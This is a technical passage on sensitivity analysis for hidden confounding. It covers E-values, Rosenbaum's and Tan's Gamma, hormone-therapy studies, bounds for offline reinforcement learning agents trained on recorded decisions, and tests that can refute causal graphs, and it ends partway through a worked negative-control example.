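The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's Γ limits only how much people's odds of treatment can differ. It is the largest possible ratio between the odds of two people with the same recorded characteristics. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) gives the example of a hidden cause that raises the chance of treatment from 30% to 70%, so that Γ = (0.7/0.3)/(0.3/0.7) = 5.4. It warns that reading Γ as a ratio of probabilities, which is only 2.33 here, makes a result look more robust than it is. In the hospital's records, resistant patients' odds of treatment are 55 times those of other patients. Patients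 with the same blood pressure have equal odds, so Γ falls to 1 once the records include blood pressure.

An analyst raises Γ until the conclusion fails. Suppose 100 matched pairs each contain one treated and one untreated patient, only one of whom recovers, and that in 80 pairs it is the treated one. If the treatment does nothing and Γ is 2, hidden differences could produce up to 67 such pairs on average, and 80 or more would turn up less than 1% of the time. If Γ is 3, they could produce 75 on average, and 80 or more would turn up about 15% of the time. The conclusion therefore survives a Γ of 2 but not of 3. (For Γ applied to sequences of actions, see "Sensitivity analysis for agents trained on recorded data".)

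Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett's robustness value, designed for linear regression, is the share q of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that a hidden cause would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. If the treatment explains a share R² of the remaining variation in the outcome, then q²/(1 − q) = R²/(1 − R²). Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, apply it to the link between low income and death among 1,461 Americans, where R² is 0.62% and q is 7.6%.

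### Calibrating against measured causes

Most readers will not know whether 7.6% is a lot, so analysts compare such numbers with variables they have measured. Inoue and colleagues found that a hidden cause related to income and death three times as strongly as sex is would not cancel their estimate. This comparison covers only the best estimate, and a hidden cause that explained 2.7% of the variation would bring the confidence interval down to zero. Age would have been a harder test than sex, because it predicts death over two decades much better.

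VanderWeele and colleagues note that an E-value of 2 is more reassuring for deaths from all causes than for suicide, which has known risk factors with ratios of 5 or even 10. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, suggest publishing the largest associations between the measured variables and the outcome, so that readers can see what is normal in that dataset. For reviews that pool many studies, a working group on medical evidence has proposed comparing the E-value with a measured "reference confounder". *How to report E-values for meta-analyses* suggests improvements to this proposal.

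A hidden cause matters only for the strength it has left after the analyst adjusts for everything measured. Income, for example, may add little once the analyst has accounted for education, occupation and home ownership. But comparing a hidden cause with the measured ones assumes that they are similar. A hospital that had recorded only age and sex would have had no measured cause nearly as strong as resistance to use for comparison.

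How common a hidden cause is can matter as much as its strength. Leppälä examines a finding that formula-fed babies had about 1.6 times the odds of later developing type 2 diabetes. The mother's own diabetes could be the hidden cause, since it multiplies the child's odds by 3.4. In the worst case, where nearly three quarters of breastfeeding mothers have diabetes, it could explain the whole association if it were 1.35 times as common among mothers who never breastfed as among those who did. A published estimate of that ratio is 1.36. If at most 30% of breastfeeding mothers have diabetes, explaining the association would take an odds ratio of 5.7 between the mother's diabetes and never breastfeeding, and the published estimate amounts to about 1.6.

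### Disputes over the E-value

The E-value always assumes the least favourable prevalence. In *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, Sjölander and Greenland show how much this assumption can matter, using the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients and treating 14 recorded characteristics as the complete set of confounders. Users of certain painkillers had 1.24 times the risk of a later psychiatric diagnosis before adjustment and 1.15 times after adjustment for all 14, so leaving them out caused a bias of only 7%. The E-value of the unadjusted figure was 1.79, while the true values of a and b for the 14 characteristics together were 9.93 and 261.

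Those values are so large because a and b compare the most extreme combinations of characteristics, even if hardly anyone has them. Several modest causes together may therefore easily exceed a high E-value, so it can give false comfort. Causes that exceed an E-value may also produce little bias, so a low one can cause needless alarm. In the Swedish data, adjusting for five characteristics brought the bias below 1%, but the analysts had to adjust for 11 before the guaranteed minimum RR/B rose above 1.

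VanderWeele and colleagues had already offered a partial answer, arguing that an analyst who will accept a small error needs to consider only a coarser version of the hidden cause. In their example, a cause with an unlimited a and a b of 55.6 can be grouped into five categories that remove almost all the bias, and the ratios for the grouped version are only 2.17 and 1.55. Sjölander and Greenland reply that few practitioners could guess the strength of a hypothetical grouping of an unmeasured cause. Both sides accept that the E-value is most useful when analysts suspect one specific hidden cause.

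In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum argue that calculating E-values automatically "may give an excuse not to think seriously about confounding". *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) then examined 516 E-values from 87 papers. The median was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it likely, so the E-value seems to have had little influence on their judgment. VanderWeele and Mathur note that 33 of the papers gave no E-value for the confidence interval. In at least a quarter of the analyses where researchers dismissed confounding, the E-value for the confidence interval was 1, which means the data were compatible with no effect even without unmeasured confounding.

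Some papers use a fixed E-value as a threshold for causation. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis, cannabidiol*, a study of cannabis and cancer, cites 1.25 as the threshold for a potentially causal effect, which any risk ratio above 1.04 would meet. *The impossible confounder* (Costa, 2025) attributes to Cornfield the much weaker condition that the product of the confounder's risk ratios with the exposure and the outcome must reach the observed ratio. For smoking, two ratios of 3.5 would satisfy this condition, although together they can account for a risk ratio of at most 2.04.

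E-values also cover only confounding. VanderWeele and Ding say in their original paper that selection bias, measurement error and missing data need separate attention. Fox, Adrien and colleagues argue in *Invited commentary* that epidemiologists' focus on confounding makes it seem like the biggest problem, when other biases may matter as much.

In reply to the critics, VanderWeele and Mathur propose that researchers report E-values for both the estimate and the interval, name the hidden causes they have in mind, and compare the E-values with known or measured associations. They also want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis, because researchers may otherwise report E-values only when they are high. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes*, a pooled analysis, is an example of more careful reporting. It gives E-values of 1.63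 for the estimate and 1.16 for the interval, calls the latter "only modest", and does not treat either as evidence of causation. The proposals would improve on common practice, since 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same journals did not discuss unmeasured confounding. They do not extend the E-value to other kinds of bias.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

For years, observational studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses for two decades, the risk of a major coronary event among current users was 0.61 times that among women who had never used hormones (95% interval 0.52–0.71). The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to take either oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. In 2002 it reported that the risk of heart disease was 1.29 times as high among the women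 taking hormones as among those taking the placebo (1.02–1.63).

An analyst with the nurses' results would have calculated E-values of 2.7 for the estimate and 2.2 for the interval, both higher than the 1.82 typical of papers that dismissed confounding. Changing the estimate from 0.61 to 1.29 would have required a hidden cause with both ratios at 3.65. Women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better off, so confounding may well explain part of the disagreement. Even so, a sensitivity analysis would probably have made the protective effect look fairly secure.

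In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if they were from a series of trials. They compared women who were just starting hormones with similar women who were not, and counted events from that moment. The original comparison had included women who had already taken hormones for years. The new ratio was 1.42 for the first two years (0.92–2.20) and 0.96 for the whole follow-up (0.78–1.18). It was 0.84 for women who started within ten years of the menopause and 1.12 for the others. The women in the trial had an average age of 63, and many were long past the menopause. Hernán and colleagues concluded that length of follow-up and time since the menopause largely explained the remaining differences from the trial, but the intervals are wide, so the agreement is loose.

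Late follow-up can hide a therapy's harm even in a randomized trial. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 women each include 100 who are prone to heart attacks, and one group takes hormones. In the first two years, 50 of the prone women on hormones have a heart attack, compared with 20 of the prone women not taking them. After that the therapy has no effect, and over the following years, in both groups, 20% of the prone women who have not yet had a heart attack and 1% of the other women have one.

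| | With hormones | Without hormones |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in the first two years | 50 | 20 |
| Women still free of heart attacks | 950 | 980 |
| Heart attacks after that | 19 | 25 |
| Later risk | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Total heart attacks | 69 | 45 |

The therapy raised the total number of heart attacks by half, but a study that enrols only the women still free of heart attacks after two years finds a risk ratio of 0.78, so the therapy looks protective. The E-value is about 1.9, and an analyst who looked for a common cause of taking hormones and having heart attacks would find none. A more careful analyst might notice that fewer women prone to heart attacks remain in the hormone group and treat this difference as a hidden cause, since the bounding factor applies however the groups came to differ. Correcting for it would bring the ratio to 1, which is right for the later years. No choice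 of a and b can reveal the overall increase, because the early heart attacks happened before the study began.

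## Sensitivity analysis for agents trained on recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains agents on records of decisions made by people or older software. It suits fields such as medicine, where an untrained agent's experiments would be dangerous. Most versions assume the records contain everything that influenced both the decisions and their results. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) consider this assumption almost always false when nobody knows exactly how the decision-makers chose. Doctors act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, and much of this never reaches the medical record.

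*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as its main example. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and it also makes sepsis harder to survive. An agent trained on records that omit the heart failure will overestimate how much early antibiotics improve survival. The paper traces this bias to the difference between P(y | x, a), which the records give, and P(y | x, do(a)), which the agent needs.

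Developers can also create a hidden confounder by simplifying the data. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, mention a model of diabetes treatment that describes each patient by a single measure of blood sugar. Kidney function affects how diabetes progresses, and guidelines tell doctors to adjust treatment for it, so a model that omits kidney function may misjudge the treatments' effects.

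Larger networks do not solve the problem of hidden confounding. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that even CQL, a standard method that gives low values to actions the data rarely contain, cannot handle hidden confounders. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that methods like this protect against errors from having too few examples, not against hidden confounding.

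### The marginal sensitivity model

The statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed a way to limit hidden confounding in 2006, called the marginal sensitivity model. Let e be the share of recorded cases in situation x in which the decision-makers took action a, and let e_u be that share among people of hidden type u. The model assumes that the odds differ by at most a factor of Γ:

1/Γ ≤ [e_u / (1 − e_u)] / [e / (1 − e)] ≤ Γ.

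If e = 0.4 and Γ = 2, a hidden type's chance of receiving the action can be anywhere from 25% to 57%. Tan's Γ compares one type with the average, whereas Rosenbaum's compares two people with each other. Two people who each differ from the average by a factor of 2 can differ from each other by a factor of 4, so the same Γ allows more confounding in Tan's model.

The recorded cases of action a contain too many people of the types that often received it. By Bayes' rule, type u's share of these cases is e_u/e times its share of everybody in situation x. Giving each case a weight of w = e/e_u restores the right proportions. Since 1/e_u = 1 + (1 − e_u)/e_u, the weight can also be written as

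w = e + e(1 − e_u)/e_u.

The model keeps (1 − e_u)/e_u between (1 − e)/(eΓ) and Γ(1 − e)/e, so

e + (1 − e)/Γ ≤ w ≤ e + Γ(1 − e).

With e = 0.4 and Γ = 2, the weights lie between 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6.

Suppose the action succeeded in half of its recorded cases. The auditor does not know which weight belongs to which case, so considers the worst arrangement, in which every success has a weight of 0.7. The weights must average 1 because the types' shares add up to 100%, so the failures have a weight of 1.3. The success rate under do(a) is then 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Swapping the weights gives 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65, so the true rate lies between 0.35 and 0.65.

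A more direct argument gives the same range. The 40% of people who received the action succeeded half the time. Nobody knows how the other 60% would have done with it, but if Γ = 2, their success rate must be between 0.25 and 0.75. The lower limit of the range is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35.

Without the requirement that the weights average 1, the upper limit would rise to 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2024) notes that many methods relax such requirements to simplify the calculation, and that the resulting bounds are too cautious. Bounds are called sharp if the data and the stated assumptions allow no tighter ones.

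### The critical Γ

An auditor seldom knows the true Γ, but can report the smallest Γ at which some other policy might be at least as good as the agent's. People who know the data can then discuss whether anything missing from the records could have influenced the decisions that strongly. Namkoong and colleagues call this critical Γ the design sensitivity, and also use the term for the Γ at which a policy's worst-case value falls below a safety threshold.

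Suppose an agent learns from the invented hospital's records in "Causal models, world models and what an audit compares", and the records omit blood pressure. It will give everybody the drug, because 74% of treated patients survived and only 32% of the others did. With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, the critical Γ is the ratio of the two success rates or of the two failure rates, whichever is larger, because hidden confounding of that strength could have produced the same records even if the drug had no effect. Survival was 2.3 times as common among treated patients, and death was 2.6 times as common among untreated ones, so the critical Γ is 2.6.

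In this example, the true strength is known to be a Γ of 15, because resistance was 15 times as common among treated patients as among the others. The drug does lower survival. The hospital's doctors could have warned the auditor, since high blood pressure multiplied the odds of treatment by 22 compared with the average patient.

The critical Γ shows when a preference could be wrong, but not how large the resulting loss would be. At Γ = 15, the hospital's records are consistent with a loss of up to 0.25 from treating everybody instead of nobody, and the actual loss is 0.15. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests reporting a range, such as "policy improves survival by 2–8% under plausible confounding", and deploying a policy only if the lower bound of its range is above a set threshold.

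If two policies mostly agree, bounding the difference between their values is better than bounding each value separately, because the uncertainty cancels wherever they choose the same action. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives exact formulas under Tan's model for a policy's worst-case value and for its worst-case improvement over another policy.

### Confounding that acts at every step

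A small influence on each decision can add up over a sequence. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which treatment does nothing and the outcome depends on a hidden coin. Suppose heads means the patient will do well, and the odds of treatment at each decision are 1.1 to 1 after heads and 1 to 1.1 after tails. The chance of treatment is then 52% after heads and 48% after tails, a difference that hardly matters for a single decision. But twenty treatments in a row are 1.1²⁰ = 6.7 times as likely after heads as after tails. Of the patients treated every time, 87% do well, compared with 13% of those never treated. An agent trained on these records would conclude that constant treatment is highly effective.

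The influence builds up because the same coin affects all twenty decisions. A robot that must complete twenty steps might instead face a new hidden factor at each one, such as a gust of wind. Suppose the recorded success rate is 95% per step, and the recorded policy chose the relevant action half the time. With Γ = 1.1, the sharp lower bound for one step is 94.75%, so the bound for the whole task falls only from 36% to 34%. A cruder calculation, which uses the smallest weight at every step and lets the weights average less than 1, would give 14%.

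This difference helps explain why two early papers reached opposite conclusions. Namkoong and colleagues found useful bounds only when hidden information affected a single decision. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, found useful bounds for tasks that never end, but assumed that past actions do not influence the hidden factor. In one of their tests, the recorded policy seemed to choose between two actions at random, but a hidden factor moved each action's probability between 1/4 and 3/4, which corresponds to Γ = 3. Bounds calculated with Γ = 3 contained the true value in every version of the test.

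Researchers disagree about hidden traits that never change, such as a patient's social class. Kallus and Zhou say their assumption allows such traits. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, treats them as the hard case, because the patient's earlier history then helps predict what happens next even when the current state is known. Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise analysts to check for this pattern and, if they find it, to measure more variables or use a different kind of model.

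In *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, Tan (2023) allows hidden factors to persist across decisions and sets a separate limit on confounding for each decision. An auditor could then assume strong confounding when a patient arrives and little afterwards. But the bounds apply to fixed sequences such as "always treat", while most agents react to what they observe.

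### Results in simulation

Namkoong and colleagues tested their single-decision method on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states, eight treatment combinations and at most five decisions. Simulated doctors were more likely to give antibiotics on arrival to patients who were going to improve anyway, and based their later decisions only on recorded signs. In the simulator, giving antibiotics on arrival is better than waiting. With a true Γ of 5 by Rosenbaum's definition, the method supported this conclusion up to a Γ of 5.6, while a cruder formula supported it only up to 1.75.

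A second simulator modeled speech therapy for autistic children, with two decisions. With no actual confounding, the two critical values were 2.78 and 1.32. In another version, with a true Γ of 2, the therapy that looked better was actually worse, and standard methods chose it. The new bounds showed that confounding of this strength could account for all of its apparent advantage.

The critical Γ depends on the calculation method as well as the data, so auditors should state which method they used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes a limit of about 1.5 to confounding at every decision. But the low values in these two experiments, 1.75 and 1.32, come from applying the cruder formula to confounding at one decision.

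Bruns-Smith compared bounds from two methods on four small tasks in which hidden information affected only the first decision. One method assumes that the hidden information is new at each step, and the other, from Namkoong and colleagues, allows it to persist.

| Task | Recorded policy | New policy, ignoring confounding | Lower bound, new factor each step | Lower bound, factor may persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
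| Toy (3 states) | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Graph (8 states) | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Discrete MC (22 states) | −18.2 | −15.7 | −16.0 | −64.5 |
| Gridworld (16 states) | −0.50 | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |

The new policy is certain to beat the recorded one in three tasks under the first assumption, but in only one under the second. Part of this gap arises because the two methods define Γ differently. When Bruns-Smith used the same Γ for both, the persistent bounds improved in the first two tasks but remained useless in the others.

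Bruns-Smith also compared model-free evaluation, which estimates the value of each action directly from the records, with model-based evaluation, which works through the transition probabilities. In this comparison, hidden factors could affect every decision. The model-free lower bound fell below the value of the recorded policy at Γ = 6 in the graph task and before Γ = 3 in the other three. The model-based bound stayed at or above that value in the graph and MC tasks at every Γ tested, up to 10. It was tighter partly because it required each hidden type's action probabilities to add up to 1. With the model-based method, the analyst could also set a second number, Δ, to limit how much the hidden factor changes the odds of each next state. For instance, an engineer may know that wind can push a robot slightly off course but cannot carry it across the room.

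### Sharper estimates

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, limit the transition probabilities directly. They assume that the true probability of each next state is at most Λ times the recorded probability, and at least 1/Λ times it. The worst-case average value of the next state is then

(1/Λ) × (average value) + (1 − 1/Λ) × (average over the worst 1/(Λ + 1) of cases).

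With Λ = 2, this is half the overall average plus half the average of the worst third. For an action that succeeds half the time, it gives 0.25. Tan's model gave 0.35 because it treats the outcomes of the 40% who received the action as known.

Their bounds are sharp for any number of actions, whereas earlier bounds based on action probabilities were not sharp for more than two. If some of the intermediate estimates are wrong, the bounds may widen but remain valid. Bruns-Smith and Zhou object to limiting the transitions directly, because practitioners can judge more credibly how strongly a hidden factor influenced decisions than how much it distorted the probability of every next state.

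*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses sharp bounds to choose a policy for a single decision. In simulated data with a true Γ of 2, the resulting policy improved on random treatment by 1.12, slightly less than the 1.30 achieved by a standard method that ignores confounding. With a true Γ of 8, the sharp-bounds policy improved on random treatment by 0.66, compared with 0.07 for the standard method. The sharp-bounds method was given the correct Γ in these runs. When the true Γ was 7, it still did better than the standard method with its Γ set as high as 100.

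They also used data from a randomised trial of aspirin and heparin for stroke. They removed 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then deleted blood pressure from the records. Their method gave the best results at Γ = 24. Yet if the trial's four groups were equal in size and half the patients had above-average pressure, these deletions amount to a Γ of only 2 or 3. The Γ that produces the best policy is therefore a poor measure of how much confounding the data contain.

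### When the hidden cause leaves nothing to chance

The marginal sensitivity model can also give a precise but wrong answer at every finite value of Γ. In the medical example from "When an error in a causal model becomes dangerous", a second drug fixes blood pressure, Z, at 1. An auditor with no records of that drug could treat Z as the exposure, since 40% of the training patients had Z = 1 without the drug. Treatment 0 worked for half of these patients, so at Γ = 2 the model bounds its success rate under do(Z = 1) between 0.35 and 0.65. Treatment 1 worked for all of them. Since every outcome is a success and the weights average 1, the model gives treatment 1 a success rate of exactly 1.0 for any finite Γ.

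The true rates are 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1. Raising Γ moves the lower limit for treatment 0 towards 0.2 but never reaches it, and does not change the result for treatment 1. An auditor who assumed that the agent's model stayed within the same limits would conclude, at any finite Γ, that the agent prefers treatment 1. But an agent with the alternative model in that example would choose treatment 0.

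Ishikawa and colleagues explicitly assume that every hidden type has some chance of each exposure, but in the example the patient's type fixes Z. Two of the five types always have Z = 1, so their correct weight is 0.4/1 = 0.4. The other three never do, so no record with Z = 1 represents them, and their weight would be 0.4/0, which is undefined. The correct weights of the recorded cases therefore average 0.4. If the auditor counts the missing 60% of patients as unknown, the range for treatment 1 becomes 0.4 to 1.0, as in "What observed behaviour leaves undetermined".

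The problem is not visible in the records. The overall share of patients with Z = 1 is 0.4, so the data would pass the usual check that no exposure is too rare. Even if every type had a slight chance of exposure, that might not help in practice. If the three missing types had Z = 1 once in a thousand cases, treatment 1 would fail in about one of every 2,000 records with Z = 1. The bounds would not include the true rate until Γ exceeded 600, and a sample of 500 records would probably contain no failures.

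Agents trained on the records of older software are especially prone to this error. Unlike a doctor, a program usually gives the same output for the same input. If the program used an unlogged input, each hidden type had either a 0% or a 100% chance of each action. To create an experiment without confounding, the developer could have the old program choose at random in a small share of cases and record which ones. If no such experiment exists, the auditor should report both the critical Γ and the range obtained with no limit on confounding.

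### Applying these methods to agents

An auditor can calculate a critical Γ from the records and the agent's choice in each situation, without knowing the agent's causal model. This value measures how much the agent's policy depends on the absence of hidden confounding, but not whether the agent has allowed for such confounding. An agent trained by a standard offline method acts as if Γ were 1, whatever the true value.

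Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions, to choose a plausible Γ. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest comparing hidden factors with recorded ones, as epidemiologists do. An auditor can do this by removing one recorded variable and calculating how much that variable changed the odds of each action among cases that otherwise look the same.

If software made the recorded decisions, an auditor who still has the program can measure the effect of an unlogged input more directly, by running the program with different values of that input and observing how its action probabilities change. For a robot trained on a human operator's choices, a second operator could choose actions from the recorded camera images alone. If the two operators chose differently, the first may have used something the cameras missed, although people also differ for other reasons.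 General-purpose language models are harder to assess because their training text comes from millions of people and contains no fixed list of actions, so e has no clear meaning outside a narrow set of logged decisions.

Γ measures the strength of hidden confounding within an assumed causal graph, so the auditor must also vary the graph. Suppose the hospital's records do include blood pressure and nothing else is hidden. The survival rate under do(drug = 1) is then 0.25 if blood pressure influenced who received the drug, but 0.74 if the drug influenced blood pressure. The rates differ by 0.49 even though Γ is 1 in both graphs. For a sequence of decisions, the auditor should calculate a critical Γ for each plausible graph, including one where a hidden trait persists across steps and one where hidden factors are new at each step. The lowest value is the cautious one to report unless there is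 good reason to reject its graph.

No published study appears to have taken the steps in the last column of this table.

| Step | Closest published work | Untried on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a critical Γ | Simulated sepsis and autism policies (Namkoong and colleagues) | Use a deployed agent's policy and its own training records |
| Find the worst case within a transition model | Tasks with at most 22 states (Bruns-Smith) | Use a learned simulator that predicts camera images |
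| Hide a known cause and test the bounds | Stroke trial without blood pressure (Hess and colleagues) | Hide an input that an older program or a robot's operator used |
| Vary the graph as well as Γ | Persistent and new hidden factors (Bruns-Smith) | Compare all the graphs an auditor considers plausible |
| Limit confounding in the agent's own model | Bounds with no limit on its strength (Bellot and colleagues) | Predict the agent's choices at each Γ and check them |

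The second step would be the hardest to scale up. Tan's weights require the probability of each recorded action in each situation, but a robot's camera almost never records exactly the same situation twice. So the auditor would have to estimate those probabilities with another learned model, and Γ does not cover that model's errors.

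## Tests that can show a causal model to be wrong

Sensitivity analysis cannot establish whether hidden confounding exists. To find out, an auditor needs a test that the causal model could fail. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) point out in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* that an analyst can always ask what a hidden cause would do, but may not have data that could reveal one.

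These tests can refute a causal model but cannot confirm it. A testable implication is a pattern that the data must show if the model is right. If the pattern is missing, the model is wrong, another of the test's assumptions is wrong, or the sample is unrepresentative by chance. If the pattern is present, the test rules out neither the model nor any other model with the same implication. For example, the two coin-flip models in "Causal models, world models and what an audit compares" pass the same observational tests, although treatment has an effect in only one.

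Good performance does not confirm a causal model. *CausalGame* (2026) tests whether language model agents can work out the hidden mechanism of a game. Some runs that reached the best possible outcome still scored zero on causal reasoning, because the agents had survived by trial and error.

### What a graph implies about the data

A graph's testable implications come from its missing arrows. Suppose a greenhouse has a heater on a timer (H), a slightly noisy thermometer (R), and an accurate second instrument that records the air temperature (A). A rule called d-separation gives the independences that any graph of these variables implies. To apply it, the analyst checks whether the variables held fixed block every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point.

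- A chain (H → A → R) or a fork (H ← A → R) is open until the analyst holds the middle variable fixed.
- A collider, where two arrows meet (H → A ← R), is blocked until the analyst holds the middle variable, or one of its effects, fixed. If the air is warm while the heater is off, something else must have warmed it, so fixing A links its causes.

If every path between two variables is blocked, they must be independent among cases that share the same values of the fixed variables.

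| Graph | What the data must show |
|---|---|
| H → A → R (the air determines the reading) | At any given air temperature, the reading is unrelated to the heater |
| H → A ← R (the reading determines the air) | The reading is unrelated to the heater |
| H → R → A (the heater acts through the reading) | At any given reading, the air temperature is unrelated to the heater |

In a real greenhouse, the reading is higher when the heater is on, which refutes the second graph. Because the thermometer is noisy, the air also tends to be warmer when the heater is on, even at moments with the same reading, which refutes the third. The data are compatible with the first graph, which is the true one.

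### Wrong graphs that pass

The graph H ← A ← R wrongly has the reading determine the air temperature, but it also passes, because it implies the same single independence as the true graph. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and no test of independence can distinguish them. Here the auditor can rule out the wrong graph another way, because the heater runs on a timer and nothing in the greenhouse affects it. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it passes whatever the data show. An auditor who adds arrows to be safe therefore makes the graph harder to refute.

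A wrong graph can also pass because two effects cancel. Suppose the indoor temperature equals the outdoor temperature plus the warmth from the heating, and an agent adjusts the heating to keep a greenhouse at 20°C. The agent adds 15 degrees when it is 5°C outside and 25 degrees when it is −5°C. The indoor temperature stays at 20°C apart from small random disturbances, so the records show no association between the indoor temperature and either the outdoor temperature or the heating. A graph in which neither affects the indoor temperature therefore passes the test. The error becomes visible only when the cancellation fails, for example on a night too cold for the heater to maintain 20°C.

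Faithfulness is the assumption that the only independences in the data are those the graph implies. A common defence of it is that causal effects would cancel exactly only by a coincidence with zero probability. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* that this defence fails for structured mechanisms, such as deterministic ones, and that near-cancellations are quite likely in finite data. Faithfulness is especially doubtful for agents that control something well, because they cancel disturbances. An auditor should not conclude from such an agent's records that an arrow is absent, unless somebody varied the agent's actions at random.

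Faithfulness matters only for that conclusion. If a graph implies that two variables are independent and the data show that they are not, the graph is wrong whether or not other effects cancel.

### How many violations are too many

A graph with dozens of variables can imply thousands of independences, and even the true graph will fail some of the tests. The false alarm rate is unknown even when an analyst tests each independence at the 5% level, because no general-purpose test of conditional independence keeps to its stated error rate for every kind of data. Eulig and colleagues ran simulations in which the true graph failed up to 20% of its tests in some settings, even after standard corrections for multiple testing. They also checked three graphs that experts accept or that engineers derived from a system's design.

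| Data | Variables | Arrows | Records | Implied independences violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling proteins in immune cells | 11 | 19 | 853 | 8% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 398 | 50% |
| Delays in a cloud application | 39 | 40 | 432 | 22% |

A raw count of violations would lead us to reject all three graphs, so Eulig and colleagues compare each graph with shuffled versions of itself. They keep the arrows in place and reassign the variables' names at random. Each shuffled graph implies the same number of independences as the original, and testing them involves holding the same number of variables fixed, so the tests should be about as prone to error. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more violations than the original. For the proteins it was 3.1%, and all three graphs did significantly better than chance at the 5% level.

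The method also shows when a graph is too uninformative to test. The greenhouse chain has six possible labellings, and two of them have the air temperature in the middle. A third of the shuffled graphs are therefore equivalent to the original, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/3.

Eulig and colleagues found that beating shuffled graphs is often hard. They simulated experts who knew all the arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. On all three datasets, experts who knew the arrows among up to 80% of the variables typically produced graphs that were not significantly better than random. On the protein data, two of three learning algorithms also inferred graphs that were not significantly better than random.

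A graph can be much better than random and still be wrong. In *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) start from the opposite hypothesis, that the graph is true, and look for evidence against it in a single unusual event. Their principle is that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a fault starts in one of a cloud application's eleven services. Among the other ten, the most surprising value had a one in 10,000 chance, given the values of its supposed causes. If the graph were right, at least one of the ten would be that surprising in only about one event in 1,000, so the auditor can reject the graph.

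The auditor must know where the fault began, or at least the maximum number of places where it could have begun. The auditor also must not have picked the event because it looked odd in the data used for the test. In another cloud application, the graph derived from the links between services did better than the shuffled graphs. But the outlier tests rejected it more often than false alarms would explain, and under heavy traffic they rejected it for almost every fault. They rejected the graph of a laboratory light experiment, whose causal structure is well understood, no more often than expected by chance.

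### Negative controls

None of these tests targets the effect the auditor cares about most. Epidemiologists can check a particular effect for hidden confounding by repeating their analysis on a causal link they know does not exist. A negative-control outcome is a variable that the exposure cannot affect, and a negative-control exposure is one that cannot affect the outcome. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, give an example from research on air pollution and mortality. Pollution cannot affect deaths on the previous day, so those deaths can serve as the control outcome. For the same reason, the next day's pollution can serve as the control exposure.

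*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccination in older people that used such a control. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often during the flu season, but the association was almost the same before the season, when there was little flu to prevent. This suggests that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. For COVID-19 vaccines, *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* mentions using infection in the first ten days after the injection as a control, since that is too early for the vaccine to have worked.

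Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, advise researchers first to name the bias they suspect and its likely direction. Researchers should then list variables with no causal link to the exposure or outcome, and keep those that share the suspected source of bias. They should decide what will count as a null result before repeating the main analysis with the control in place of the original variable. A control that does not share the source of bias will give a null result even if the main result is badly confounded. No test can verify that the source is shared, so researchers have to argue for it, but a review of 184 papers found that only 4.3% explained why they assumed it.

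Suppose the invented hospital's records omit blood pressure but note whether each patient's symptoms were mild on arrival. Symptoms were mild for 80% of the resistant patients and 20% of the others. The drug cannot change symptoms that patients had before taking it, and resistance affects both those symptoms and survival, so symptoms on arrival are a suitable control outcome.

| | Treated | Untreated | Difference (points) |
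|---|---|---|---|
| Survived | 74.1% | 32.0% | +42.2 |
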